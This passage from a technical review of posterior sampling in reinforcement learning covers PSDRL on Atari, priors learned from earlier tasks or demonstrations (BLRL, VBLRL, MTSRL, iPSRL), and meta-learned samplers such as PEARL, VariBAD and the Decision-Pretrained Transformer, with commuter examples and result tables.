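*Posterior Sampling for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sasso, Conserva and Rauber, 2023) applied posterior sampling to Atari video games, where the agent sees only images. Its algorithm, PSDRL, compresses each image into a short list of numbers called a latent state. A neural network with a memory predicts the next latent state and the reward. As in MPC-PSRL, the agent samples only the last layer's weights, using Bayesian linear regression.

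PSDRL trains a single value network throughout and updates it a little after each draw, because solving every sampled model from scratch would take far too much computation. The value network changes slowly, so the agent might behave almost the same way after every draw if it relied on this network alone. To choose an action, PSDRL therefore uses the sampled model to predict the reward and the next latent state, and adds the value network's estimate for that state. A new draw can then change the agent's behaviour immediately, though only through predictions one step ahead.

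The value network can also retain what the agent learned from older observations. This helps because PSDRL can store only a limited number of observations, and it has to recompute its posterior from them as its features change. When Sasso and colleagues trained a new value network for each draw, with four times as many updates, the agent learned more slowly, even though total computation rose by about 60%.

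PSDRL was tested on 55 games, with three random seeds each, and compared with three other algorithms. DreamerV2 was a leading model-based algorithm at the time. The other two sample values without a model: Bootstrapped DQN with fixed random prior functions, the ensemble method of Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, and Successor Uncertainties, which uses Bayesian linear regression. On the human scale in the table, 0% is the score of a random agent and 100% is that of a professional player. On the record scale, 100% is the human world record.

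| | PSDRL | DreamerV2 | Bootstrapped DQN with priors | Successor Uncertainties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median, human scale | 23% | 18% | 7% | 0% |
| Mean, human scale | 58% | 100% | 0% | 21% |
| Mean, record scale | 6% | 8% | 0% | 0% |

PSDRL did better than the two methods that sample values in almost all the games. It had a higher median than DreamerV2 but lower means. A few games can dominate the mean on the human scale. Successor Uncertainties' lead over Bootstrapped DQN on that measure comes almost entirely from one game, Berzerk. Sasso and colleagues describe PSDRL as "competitive" with DreamerV2, which seems fair.

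These scores reflect learning speed more than final performance. Sasso and colleagues measured performance every 10,000 steps and averaged it over the whole run. In a single game, an agent that quickly reached 23% and stayed there would get about the same average as one that improved steadily from 0% to 46%. Training stopped after a million steps, or four million frames. The competing algorithms' original settings were meant for 200 million frames, so Sasso and colleagues retuned them for the shorter runs, which makes the comparison of early learning fairer. The results don't show which algorithm would be best after full training.

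Sasso and colleagues also compared PSDRL with two versions of the system that lacked posterior sampling. Both used their current best model and sometimes acted at random. One reduced the rate of random actions from 100% to 1% over the first 50,000 steps, and the other did so over all one million. In Freeway, where rewards are rare, PSDRL quickly learned the best policy. The first version settled on a worse policy, and the second learned much more slowly.

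This is the most direct evidence that posterior sampling itself helps in games, because everything else stayed the same. The two schedules are extreme, though. The second agent still acted at random half the time after 500,000 steps, and a schedule between them might have done better than either.

PSDRL also departs from PSRL in ways that limit exploration. It draws a new model after a fixed number of steps, which can be mid-episode, and it treats everything in the network before the last layer as certain. Sasso and colleagues acknowledge that games with very rare rewards would need less frequent redrawing, more planning and more stored observations, which would take more computing resources. The algorithm also assumes that actions have predictable results, and the test games had no added randomness.

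PSDRL's main rival, DreamerV2, has since improved. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes successive gains in Atari from SimPLe, an early model-based algorithm, through IRIS and DIAMOND to DreamerV3. These algorithms used 100,000 steps in the real game, a tenth of what PSDRL had. The 2023 comparison with DreamerV2 is therefore no longer evidence that PSDRL can compete with the best model-based methods. It also doesn't show whether adding posterior sampling to one of the newer models would make it learn faster.

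## Experiments with priors learned from earlier tasks or demonstrations

In the single-task simulations, researchers chose the priors by hand, and most chose priors that assume very little. An agent can also learn its prior from its own experience in earlier tasks or from a record of someone else doing the same task. If the agent learns the prior's parameters from a series of tasks, the prior is hierarchical. The agent keeps a distribution over tasks, which it updates from one task to the next, and a posterior for the current task, which starts as a copy of that distribution. The danger of a learned prior is negative transfer, where the agent does worse than it would have without its earlier knowledge.

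### Sorting tasks into classes

Wilson, Fern and colleagues, in *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, developed a hierarchical prior for MDPs in 2007. Their agent faces a sequence of MDPs that come at random from a fixed but unknown distribution. It assumes that these MDPs fall into classes, but it does not know how many classes there are. The prior is an infinite mixture, a model that always leaves room for another class. In the standard form of such a mixture, if $n_c$ of the agent's $n$ tasks so far belonged to class *c*, then

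$$\Pr(\text{next task is in class } c) = \frac{n_c}{n + \alpha}, \qquad \Pr(\text{next task is in a new class}) = \frac{\alpha}{n + \alpha}$$

The designer chooses α, which acts as a pseudo-count for unfamiliar tasks.

Suppose the commuter has worked in ten towns, each with a highway and a lane like the ones she knows. In six of them the bridge was open on 90% of mornings, and in the other four on 20%. She sets α to 1 and uses a uniform prior for the bridge in any new kind of town. When she starts work in an eleventh town, her beliefs are as follows:

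| | Usually open | Usually closed | New kind | Chance of taking the lane | The same under a uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any trip | 55% | 36% | 9% | 58% | 33% |
| After finding the bridge open once | 81% | 12% | 7% | 85% | 56% |
| After finding it closed once | 14% | 74% | 12% | 15% | 11% |

She learns a lot from one trip, because she mainly has to work out which kind of town she is in. The mixture also lets her recognise a town that fits neither kind. If the bridge is open on half of her trips, the probability that the town is of a new kind rises to 44% after ten trips and 85% after twenty.

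This prior does not give her a jumpstart. Suppose 60% of towns really are of the first kind and 40% of the second. On the first morning she arrives on time with probability 0.576, compared with 0.586 under the uniform prior, because the learned prior leads her to try the lane more often and the lane is slightly worse than the highway on average across these towns. By the second morning her probability is higher with the learned prior, at 0.618 compared with 0.601. Jumpstart can therefore understate the value of a good prior in posterior sampling, because the agent may use its first episode to learn which kind of task it faces.

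Wilson and colleagues found that their agent converged to the best policy significantly faster after only a small number of earlier tasks. In *Transfer Learning in Sequential Decision Problems*, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012) tested the hierarchical approach in a simple coloured maze and a complex real-time strategy game. The approach significantly improved learning speed when the tasks were hierarchically related, meaning they shared the kind of structure the prior assumes. Both results concern learning speed, and the prior cannot improve asymptotic performance if an agent without it also eventually converges to the best policy.

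These experiments come close to testing PSRL with a learned prior. According to *Model-based Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Bayesian Exploration* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2022), the agent in the 2007 method draws one complete MDP from its posterior, as Strens proposed. The paper also notes that the method infers only a class label for a new MDP and works only in discrete settings.

### When a prior costs more than it saves

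Fu and colleagues use a fair coin to illustrate the effect of a wrong prior. An agent flips the coin until a draw from its posterior has at least a 70% chance of being within 0.1 of the true probability of heads. Each prior in the table has the same weight as ten imagined flips.

| Imagined heads and tails | Real flips needed |
|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 40 |
| 7 and 3 | 48 |
| 8 and 2 | 58 |
| 9 and 1 | 68 |
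| 10 and 0 | 78 |

With a uniform prior, the agent would need about 50 flips. With the accurate prior it needs about ten fewer, roughly the number of flips that the prior counts as, and the prior with seven heads saves almost none. The prior with eight heads already causes negative transfer, and the one with ten heads adds nearly 30 flips. A bad prior can therefore add more flips than a good one saves, even though the agent has to keep flipping the coin and so always collects the data that correct its prior. In an MDP, the agent may avoid those data, as the commuter did when she was almost sure that the lane was worse.

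For finite MDPs, Fu and colleagues add a learned prior to BOSS, an earlier exploration method. The resulting method, BLRL (Bayesian Lifelong Reinforcement Learning), is related to PSRL but is optimistic. It draws several MDPs, five in their experiment, and merges them into one in which the agent can use whichever draw gives each action the best outcome. It redraws once some state-action pair has been visited a set number of times.

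They tested BLRL on a series of 300 four-room houses, in each of which the agent had to find a particular object. The layout varied but followed some patterns. For example, the bottom-left room was of a certain type in 80% of houses, and rooms of that type always contained the purple box. An agent that has learned this can go straight there. With ten rounds of 21 steps in each house, BLRL learned faster than BOSS with a fixed prior. The fixed prior also led to the best policy eventually, so the learned prior again improved learning speed but not final performance.

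Their theorem measures the quality of a prior π by its prior-mass radius:

$$d_\pi = \inf\big\{ d : \pi\big(\{p : D_{KL}(q \,\|\, p) \le d\}\big) \ge e^{-d} \big\}$$

Here *q* is the true model and $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. The radius is small if the prior puts most of its probability very close to the truth. For the fair coin, it is 0.35 under a uniform prior and 0.13 under the prior with five heads and five tails. With high probability, BLRL's policy falls short of the best one by more than a small margin on at most about

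$$\frac{S^2 A\, d_\pi}{\delta\, \epsilon^3 (1-\gamma)^6}$$

steps, apart from logarithmic factors. ε sets the margin, δ the chance of failure, and γ is the discount factor. Fu and colleagues conclude that the amount of experience needed falls in proportion to $d_\pi$.

The lemma behind this theorem supports a weaker conclusion. It bounds the number of observations the agent needs of each action by a multiple of

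$$\frac{d_\pi + \ln(1/\rho)}{\epsilon^2\delta - d_\pi}$$

where ε is now the required accuracy of the model and ρ is the posterior probability the agent may still give to inaccurate models. This makes sense only if $d_\pi$ is below ε²δ. With the settings of the coin example, ε²δ is 0.012, so even the best prior in the table is more than ten times too wide. A prior that met the condition would already give 98.8% probability to values within 0.08 of the truth, although the agent only wants to be within 0.1. The constants in the proof make the condition stricter still. When it does hold, ln(1/ρ) is usually much larger than $d_\pi$, so shrinking $d_\pi$ further hardly changes the top of the fraction. The bound therefore covers agents that know almost everything they need at the start, and the evidence that moderately good priors help comes from the experiments.

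### A learned world model for simulated robots

For continuous tasks, Fu and colleagues' algorithm, VBLRL, trains a Bayesian neural network, called the world model, on data from all the tasks so far. For each new task, it copies the means and variances of the world model's weights into a second network and trains that network on the new task alone. The world model serves as the prior for the task. Both posteriors are approximate because VBLRL uses variational inference.

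VBLRL explores differently from PSRL. At every step it searches for a good sequence of actions, as MPC-PSRL does, but it scores each sequence by its average predicted reward over up to 50 new draws of the weights. Averaging over many draws cancels much of the randomness that makes PSRL explore. Redrawing at every step also removes the persistence an agent needs in tasks like the two-ended chain, although Fu and colleagues describe the exploration as "temporally extended".

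VBLRL was tested on three simulated bodies that learn to run or hop: HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker. In some experiments, each task had a different gravity, between 0.5 and 1.5 times the normal value. In others, the sizes and masses of the body parts varied over the same range. The agent faced 40 tasks in sequence with HalfCheetah and 20 with each of the other bodies, and trained on each task for 100 iterations of 100 or 400 steps. The table gives the average reward over all tasks at the start and end of training.

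| | VBLRL | Same learner without transfer | One shared model | LPG-FTW with twice the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, gravity | 161 → 227 | −84 → −40 | 127 → 170 | −82 → −29 |
| HalfCheetah, body parts | 111 → 174 | −101 → −59 | 79 → 87 | −264 → −218 |
| Hopper, gravity | 268 → 333 | 19 → 20 | 230 → 286 | 306 → 352 |
| Hopper, body parts | 193 → 296 | 19 → 21 | 182 → 228 | 256 → 286 |
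| Walker, gravity | 249 → 334 | 4 → 210 | 218 → 269 | 141 → 166 |
| Walker, body parts | 223 → 311 | 5 → 196 | 220 → 267 | 165 → 166 |

The second column is the most useful comparison for judging the prior, because that learner has the same networks and planner as VBLRL but starts every task from scratch. VBLRL began far ahead of it in all six experiments. In Walker with varying gravity, the initial lead of 245 had halved by the end of training. In Hopper the lead grew, because the learner without transfer had made almost no progress after 100 iterations.

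The "start" scores only approximate jumpstart, because Fu and colleagues recorded results after the first rounds of predictions in each task. VBLRL makes those predictions with the world model, since the second network would overfit the few observations available. The averages include the first few tasks, when the world model had learned little, so they probably understate the prior's contribution by the end of the series. They come from three random seeds, and some are noisy. For example, VBLRL's final score of 174 in HalfCheetah with varying body parts has a standard deviation of 78.

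The runs are also too short to show asymptotic performance. Fu and colleagues limited each task to 100 iterations so that an agent would struggle to learn a good policy from scratch. They report that after enough tasks, VBLRL performed about as well as single-task agents that had trained for much longer. This suggests that the prior mostly saves training time, and that an agent without it would catch up with more training.

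Most of VBLRL's advantage at the start seems to come from the shared world model. The third column shows an earlier method that uses one model for all tasks. Fu and colleagues adapted it to use the same planner as VBLRL. In Walker with varying body parts, this method started at 220, close to VBLRL's 223, but improved only half as much during training. A separate network for each task apparently helps the agent adapt after the start.

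In Hopper with varying gravity, two lifelong-learning methods that do not learn a model, LPG-FTW and EWC, did better than VBLRL both at the start and at the end. EWC trains a single policy and penalises changes to the weights that mattered in earlier tasks. With varying body parts, LPG-FTW was ahead of VBLRL at the start but slightly behind at the end. Both methods received twice as much data per iteration as VBLRL because their basic learner is less efficient. In Hopper the extra data more than made up for this, and their basic learner did much better than VBLRL's on single tasks. The results therefore show that a strong learner can matter as much as a good prior, but not that VBLRL's transfer was worse.

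EWC also shows the clearest sign of negative transfer. In HalfCheetah with varying gravity, it scored −3,427 at the start of new tasks, while the model-based learner with no earlier knowledge scored −84. The two methods use different basic learners, so the gap does not measure the harm exactly, but Fu and colleagues also attribute EWC's poor result to trying to fit very different tasks with one policy.

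Later tasks can also damage what an agent learned in earlier ones. In HalfCheetah with varying gravity, the shared model's average score fell from 170 at the end of training on each task to 98 when it returned to old tasks. VBLRL avoids this by keeping the network it trained for each task. When it returns to a task, it makes each prediction with either that network or the world model, whichever gives predictions that vary less between draws. In Walker with varying gravity, its score rose from 334 at the end of training on each task to 364 when it returned to old tasks. The world model had kept learning and could fill gaps in what the agent knew about the old tasks.

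Fu and colleagues also tested whether more tasks make a better prior. They used MT10 and MT50, collections of 10 and 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as closing a drawer or pressing a button. These tasks differ far more than two levels of gravity do. They arrived one after another, with 150 iterations for each. On MT10, VBLRL did better than the learner without transfer but only about as well as LPG-FTW. On MT50, it did significantly better than every other method. Fu and colleagues attribute this to ten tasks being too few to learn an accurate world model. That is plausible, but the two collections also contain different tasks. A learning curve over the 50 tasks, averaged over many random orders, would be a better test.

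### A prior on the values of actions

Zhou, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Prior-Aligned Meta-RL*, put the prior on the values of actions instead of on a model of the environment. They assume that the best policy's action values at each step are a weighted sum of known features, and that the weights vary between tasks according to a Gaussian distribution. Their algorithm, MTSRL, learns the mean of this Gaussian from earlier tasks and uses it as the prior in RLSVI:

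1. In the first tasks, the agent uses a vague prior with a mean of zero.
2. After each task, it estimates the task's weights by ordinary regression, working backwards from the last step.
3. It averages these estimates over all earlier tasks and uses the result as the prior mean in the next one.

This version must be given the covariance of the Gaussian. A second version, MTSRL<sup>+</sup>, learns that too. The estimated weights differ between tasks partly because the tasks differ and partly because each estimate contains noise, so MTSRL<sup>+</sup> subtracts the expected noise covariance from the observed covariance. It then adds a constant *w* to every variance to widen the prior. Suppose the estimates of one weight in four tasks are 2, 4, 3 and 5. Their mean is 3.5 and their variance is 1.67. If the noise variance is 0.5, the corrected variance is 1.17, and with *w* = 1 the agent uses a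 prior variance of 2.17.

Widening the prior protects the agent from overconfidence, because four tasks may happen to look more alike than most, and the corrected variance can even come out negative. A prior that is too wide is usually safer than one that is too narrow, as in the commuter example.

In every new task, an MTSRL agent first explores with the vague prior and switches to the learned one only when its data are good enough for a stable regression. MTSRL therefore does not aim for a jumpstart, even with a well-learned prior. Zhou and colleagues prove that this exploration phase is short under their assumptions, but it covers the episodes in which earlier knowledge could help most.

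Their theorems concern the extra regret compared with an agent that knows the true prior. Let *J* be the number of tasks and *K* the number of episodes in each. While the agent uses the vague prior, the bound on total extra regret grows in proportion to *J*:

$$H^3 S^{3/2} \sqrt{AK}\; J$$

Once it has switched to the learned prior, the bounds, again without logarithmic factors, are

$$H^4 S^{3/2}\sqrt{AKJ} \ \text{ (known covariance)}, \qquad H^4 S^{3/2}\sqrt{AK^3J} \ \text{ (learned covariance)}$$

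These grow only with the square root of *J*, so the average loss per task from not knowing the prior shrinks towards zero as *J* increases. The bound for a known covariance falls below the first bound when *J* exceeds *H*², and the bound for a learned covariance does so when *J* exceeds *H*²*K*². With 5 steps per episode and 200 episodes per task, the threshold is 25 tasks for a known covariance and one million for a learned one.

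The theorems also don't show how much a learned prior helps. They prove that MTSRL eventually does almost as well as an agent that knows the true prior, but not that such an agent does better than one with a vague prior. The regret bounds for those two agents have the same form.

In simulations, MTSRL<sup>+</sup> needed far fewer tasks than the theoretical threshold. Zhou and colleagues simulated an agent that recommends five out of ten products to a customer, one at a time, and sees after each whether the customer likes it. Each reaction changes how likely the customer is to like the remaining products, by amounts that differ between customers. Every customer was a separate task with many episodes. After a short exploration phase, MTSRL<sup>+</sup> did slightly better than an agent whose prior was computed from the true customer parameters. After 200 customers, ordinary RLSVI had 32% more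 regret than MTSRL<sup>+</sup>. The theoretical threshold for these settings is at least hundreds of thousands of customers.

In this simulation, every product has a 50% chance of pleasing a new customer, and the products' effects on one another are independent random numbers with a mean of zero. No product is better than another across customers, so a prior learned from earlier customers cannot help the agent choose what to recommend first. It can only capture how large the values usually are and how much they vary. An agent that recommends at random expects 2.5 likes per episode, but ordinary RLSVI starts with a prior mean of zero, so it may rate products it has not tried below those it has. Part of the 32% may therefore come from correcting a poor default. A comparison with RLSVI at a sensible prior mean would show how much.

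Another algorithm in the simulation learned a prior across customers but treated each recommendation as a separate bandit problem. The prior helped it beat ordinary RLSVI at first, because it quickly learned to make recommendations that earn immediate rewards. RLSVI eventually overtook it by learning which early recommendations lead to better later ones, which the bandit algorithm could not learn.

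### Demonstrations as a prior

*Bridging Imitation and Online Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, Jain and colleagues, 2023) introduces informed PSRL (iPSRL), which uses demonstrations recorded in the same MDP the agent will learn in to update an ordinary prior, then runs PSRL as usual.

A demonstration contains two kinds of evidence. It shows what happened after each action, which the agent can use like its own experience. It also shows which actions the demonstrator chose, and a competent demonstrator tends to choose good ones. To use this second kind, the agent needs a model of the demonstrator. Hao and colleagues assume that in state *s* the demonstrator takes action *a* with probability

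$$\pi^\beta(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,a))}{\sum_{b} \exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,b))}$$

where $Q^*$ is the true value of each action under the best policy. If β is 0, the demonstrator acts at random. As β grows, the demonstrator's choices approach the best policy.

For example, the commuter might give a 1% chance to the bridge being open on 80% of mornings and a 99% chance to it being open on half of them. The lane is worth 0.72 in the first case and 0.45 in the second, while the highway is worth 0.6. She then sees a neighbour who knows the roads turn into the lane, but she does not see whether the neighbour arrives on time.

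- If β is 0, she learns nothing.
- If β is 5, the neighbour would take the lane 65% of the time in the first case and 32% in the second. One sighting raises her 1% to only 2%, but 13 sightings in 20 mornings raise it to 49%.
- If β is 50, the neighbour almost never takes the wrong road, and a single sighting raises it to 95%.

On her own, she would have waited about 100 mornings before trying the lane. Demonstrations can thus correct a prior that the agent's own behaviour would leave unchanged. How quickly they do so depends on how competent the demonstrator is and whether the agent judges that competence correctly.

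Hao and colleagues prove a regret bound that depends on the prior through one number, ε, the probability that the first policy the agent samples is not the best one. Over *K* episodes, Bayesian regret is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\varepsilon H^4 S^2 A K}\,(1 + \log K)$$

The bound on ε relies on the fact that the sampled policy and the best policy have the same distribution given the demonstrations. If a rule for guessing the best policy from the demonstrations is wrong with probability *x*, the sampled policy also differs from the guess with probability *x*. The sampled policy therefore differs from the best one with probability at most 2*x*.

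The rule they analyse picks the demonstrator's most common action in each state. For a sufficiently competent demonstrator, ε falls exponentially with the number of demonstrations *L*:

$$\varepsilon \le 2SH\left[\exp\left(-\frac{L p^2}{18}\right) + \exp\left(-\frac{L p}{36}\right)\right]$$

Here *p* is the smallest nonzero probability with which the best policy reaches any state. With 10 states, 10 steps and *p* = 0.1, the formula falls below 1 only after about 9,500 demonstrations and reaches 0.01 after about 18,000. The proof also requires a clear gap between the best action and all others in every state. With so many demonstrations from such a good demonstrator, simple imitation would work too. The theorem therefore does not cover the more interesting case of a few demonstrations from a mediocre demonstrator.

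*Efficient Online Learning with Offline Datasets for Infinite Horizon MDPs* (Tang, Jain and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to tasks that never reset. It proves that, averaged over the prior, the chance of sampling a wrong policy is never higher in a later episode than in the first. For a fixed number of steps, regret then shrinks to a small constant as ε approaches zero. The agent makes each episode one step longer than the last, following TSDE's schedule without the visit counts. The paper reports no experiments.

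Exact updates are impractical, because the demonstrator model destroys conjugacy. For their experiments, Hao and colleagues used an approximation based on RLSVI, called iRLSVI, which adds a penalty for value estimates that would make the demonstrator's choices unlikely. They compared three agents with similar ways of exploring:

- The uninformed agent ignores the demonstrations.
- The partially informed agent learns from the transitions and rewards in them, but not from the fact that the demonstrator chose those actions.
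- The fully informed agent, iRLSVI, uses both.

The test task, Deep Sea, is a grid in which the agent sinks one row per step and moves left or right. Moving right carries a penalty of 0.01 and fails 10% of the time. The agent receives a reward of 1 only if it successfully moves right ten times in a row. Under the softmax model, a demonstrator with β = 5 receives this reward in about 14% of episodes, compared with 35% for the best policy. With β = 1 the rate is 0.3%, so a small set of demonstrations would probably contain no success.

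Over 300 episodes, both agents that used the demonstrations had much lower regret than the uninformed agent, and they gained more when there were five times as many demonstrations. These two agents did about equally well when the demonstrator was poor. When the demonstrator was good, the fully informed agent did far better, because the demonstrator's choices were then very informative. The regret figures are totals over all 300 episodes, so they do not show how much of the gain came in the first few.

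Hao and colleagues also tested the agent with wrong values of β. When the true value was 5, performance changed little as long as the assumed value had the same order of magnitude. When the assumed value was much too low, the agent lost most of the benefit of modelling the demonstrator, especially with few demonstrations, and performed much like the partially informed agent.

When β is unknown, Hao and colleagues suggest estimating it from how varied the demonstrator's actions are, so someone who nearly always does the same thing counts as highly competent. This works if the demonstrator is consistent because they know what they are doing. It would fail badly if the demonstrator had a firm bad habit, because the agent would treat each repetition as strong evidence that the habit is right.

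### Separating the prior from the sampling

A learned prior and posterior sampling can each improve learning, but their effects are not additive. If the commuter in her eleventh town planned with her average beliefs, the lane would be worth 0.55 under the learned prior and 0.45 under the uniform one. She would take the highway every morning in both cases, so her experience in ten towns would make no difference. That experience helps her only if she also has a reason to try the lane. If the prior is nearly certain and correct, all draws lead to the same policy, so sampling hardly matters.

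An experiment that measures the effects of both the prior and posterior sampling needs at least four agents, one for each combination of prior (learned or vague) and method (posterior sampling or planning on the average model). The studies above include only parts of this design.

| Comparison | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| BLRL and BOSS (Fu and colleagues) | Learned or fixed prior | Optimistic exploration with several draws |
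| VBLRL with and without transfer (Fu and colleagues) | World model or a fresh start | Planner and type of network |
| VBLRL with a Bayesian or an ordinary network for each task (Fu and colleagues) | Whether the task model varies between draws | World model |
| MTSRL<sup>+</sup> and RLSVI (Zhou and colleagues) | Learned or vague prior | Random draws of action values |
| Three agents in Deep Sea (Hao and colleagues) | Use of the demonstrations | Random draws of action values |

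Four of the five comparisons vary the prior and keep the method of exploration roughly constant, so they are good evidence that a prior from related tasks or a competent demonstrator speeds up learning. Deep Sea provides the clearest evidence, because including the middle agent also separates the benefit of the demonstrator's data from the benefit of knowing that the demonstrator was competent.

Only the third comparison varies the sampling. In a task where a robot arm has to reach a goal, the agent adapted faster with a Bayesian network for each task than with an ordinary one. In Hopper and Walker, however, Fu and colleagues found that ordinary networks also worked well, so sampling from the task's posterior probably contributed little to the large gains there over the learner without transfer.

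The bandit simulation of Simchowitz and colleagues comes closer to a full design because it varied the prior and included an agent that looked one step ahead. The choice of exploration method mattered a lot in that simulation, even with a correct prior. A similar experiment in MDPs could use the houses from the BLRL test, which are small enough to compute exact posteriors. It could compare PSRL with planning on the average model under three priors: a learned one, a vague one and one learned from houses with a different layout. Testing the third prior would measure negative transfer directly, which none of these studies did for PSRL.

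## Posterior sampling in meta-learned networks and language-model agents

In a hierarchical prior, the designer chooses the mathematical form and the agent learns the parameters. A neural network trained on many tasks can learn a prior that nobody has specified, and a language model gets one from its training text. Some agents built this way sample one hypothesis and act on it, as PSRL does. Others account for all their uncertainty at every step, which helps most when gathering useful information earns no reward.

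### The sign that posterior sampling never reads

Suppose a goal is in one of four rooms, each equally likely. Every episode starts in a hall and lasts ten steps, and each room is five steps from the hall. A sign in a dead end one step from the hall shows which room holds the goal. The agent receives a small penalty for each step before it reaches the goal.

An agent that reads the sign needs seven steps: one to the sign, one back and five to the right room. PSRL draws a room it has not yet ruled out and walks there. If the room is empty, the agent stays until the episode ends, because it plans as if the goal were there. It is equally likely to fail in zero, one, two or three episodes before it finds the goal, so it needs 1.5 × 10 + 5 = 20 steps on average. With 100 rooms, PSRL would need 500 steps on average, while an agent that reads the sign would still need seven.

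As with the office on the dead-end road, PSRL ignores the sign because every MDP it can draw already specifies where the goal is, so the detour is never worthwhile in them. Bayes-optimal exploration takes the detour. Without the sign, it would also need 20 steps, so the whole difference comes from the sign.

The loss is temporary and doesn't affect final performance. An agent that reads the sign reaches the goal in the first episode every time, while PSRL does so 25% of the time. PSRL finds the room by the fourth episode at the latest, and from then on both agents walk straight there.

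In *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents*, Liu, Arumugam and colleagues (2026) describe a robot that has to deliver a package in an unfamiliar building. Posterior sampling would send it to one office after another, although a single visit to the building directory would tell it where to go. Posterior sampling showed the same weakness in the bandit simulation of Simchowitz and colleagues, where it never used the identifying actions.

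### PEARL and VariBAD

Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent on many related tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly. Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables*, introduced PEARL, a meta-learned version of posterior sampling. PEARL describes each task by a short list of numbers, *z*. In a new task, it repeats three steps:

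1. It draws *z* from its current posterior, which starts as a standard normal distribution.
2. A policy network that takes *z* as an extra input acts for a whole episode.
3. A second network converts each observed transition into a normal distribution over *z*, and the product of these distributions is the new posterior.

If transition *n* gives mean $\mu_n$ and variance $\sigma_n^2$ for one of the numbers in *z*, the posterior for that number has

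$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \sum_n \frac{1}{\sigma_n^2}, \qquad \mu = \sigma^2 \sum_n \frac{\mu_n}{\sigma_n^2}$$

The order of the transitions doesn't matter, and the network learns how much weight to give each one. The posterior gets narrower with every transition, even if the transitions conflict. For example, two transitions that give estimates of −3 and 3, each with variance 1, produce a posterior with mean 0 and variance 0.5.

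The numbers in *z* have no fixed meaning. Training shapes them to help predict the values of actions, and penalizes posteriors that are far from the standard normal. PEARL does not plan in a new task, because the policy network has already learned how to act for each *z*.

Rakelly and colleagues tested PEARL on six families of simulated walking and running tasks, which varied the direction, speed, goal or physics. PEARL needed 20 to 100 times less experience in the training tasks than three earlier meta-learning methods, and its final performance was 50–100% better in five of the six families. Much of this gain probably comes from SAC, the algorithm that trains PEARL's policy, because SAC can reuse old data, unlike the other methods.

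A navigation task tests the sampling more directly. A simulated robot has to find a goal on a semicircle and is rewarded only when it is close. PEARL started to adapt after about five episodes on average. A version that used a single best estimate of *z* instead of a random draw could not solve the task. Both versions had the same training, so sampling made the difference. However, during training the agents received a reward that guided them towards the goal, because learning from such rare rewards would have been too hard.

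Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019) argued in *VariBAD* that posterior sampling can explore very inefficiently. VariBAD also learns to infer a description of the task, but its policy network receives the mean and variance of the whole posterior instead of one draw. The agent updates this posterior at every step. During training, another network must predict the task's past and future states and rewards from the description, so the description has to include information about places the agent has not visited yet. The policy learns to maximise total reward over its whole time in a new task, so it can learn to read a sign if doing so increases that total.

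In one test, an agent must find a hidden goal in a 5 × 5 grid, with 15 steps per episode. A Bayes-optimal agent searches the possible cells systematically and, from the second episode on, performs as well as an agent that knows where the goal is. VariBAD reached this level in the third episode, while posterior sampling needed six episodes. Posterior sampling is slower because it takes the shortest route to one possible goal after another, crossing cells it has already checked.

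Zintgraf and colleagues also compared VariBAD with PEARL on four families of simulated running and walking tasks. VariBAD performed nearly as well as possible in its first episode, whereas PEARL began to perform well only in the third. In later episodes, PEARL slightly outperformed a policy that the researchers had trained with full knowledge of the task. They attribute this to PEARL's use of SAC.

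Rakelly and colleagues reported PEARL's performance after two complete episodes in each new task, so their results leave out the period in which it does worst. Posterior sampling is also at a particular disadvantage in two of the four task families, where the agent only has to discover whether to run forwards or backwards. A posterior sampler picks the wrong direction half the time and keeps it for the whole episode, although its first few rewards show the mistake. An agent that updates its beliefs at every step can turn round at once. VariBAD's advantage in these tasks comes more from faster updating than from deliberately seeking information.

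Both methods are now standard points of comparison. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes PEARL as a landmark. *Learning Task Belief Similarity with Latent Dynamics for Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses both methods as baselines, along with HyperX, a successor to VariBAD that adds exploration bonuses during training for tasks with rare rewards.

*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses posterior sampling but draws a new sample at every step. Its network learns in advance how to act for any reward that is a weighted sum of certain learned features. In a new task, only the weights are unknown, so the agent can estimate them by Bayesian linear regression. In preliminary experiments, drawing the weights at random performed about as well as choosing them optimistically. The assumed noise, which sets how much the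 agent explores, ranged from 0.03 to 15 across test environments, partly because the rewards had different scales.

### The case against Bayes-optimal exploration

The usual reply to the signpost objection is that Bayes-optimal exploration is too hard to compute in all but the smallest tasks. VariBAD avoids this planning by learning a policy in advance, but that policy isn't guaranteed to be close to optimal. VariBAD also trains its policy only on recent data, as did the methods that needed 20 to 100 times more experience than PEARL.

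Bayes-optimal exploration may also depend more heavily than PSRL on a correct prior. Suppose the commuter has 120 mornings left and gives the lane a 1% chance of being better, by 0.12 punctual arrivals a morning. If she tries the lane once, she loses 0.147 punctual arrivals on average. Even if she learned everything about the bridge from that trip, she would gain at most 0.01 × 0.12 × 119 = 0.143 on average over the remaining mornings. A Bayes-optimal commuter therefore never tries the lane, and if the lane is better, she never finds out. With PSRL, she has a 70% chance of trying it at least once.

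If someone has moved the goal since the sign went up, an agent that treats the sign as certainly correct may keep returning to an empty room. The sign would not affect PSRL, which does not take it as input.

Zintgraf and colleagues expect VariBAD to have trouble with unfamiliar tasks because its inference would be wrong and its policy would receive beliefs unlike those it was trained on. PEARL also has a learned inference network, so it shares at least the first problem. These are good reasons to suspect that Bayes-optimal methods are more fragile than posterior sampling, but a direct test would have to give both kinds of agent the same wrong prior.

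### Posterior sampling by predicting the best action

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to train a posterior sampler without computing a posterior. Their Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) uses the type of neural network behind most language models. Each training example comes from a randomly chosen task and consists of a set of observed transitions *D*, a state *s* and the best action in that state. The network learns to predict that action from *D* and *s*. In a new task, its weights stay fixed, and it learns only from the growing record of transitions in its input.

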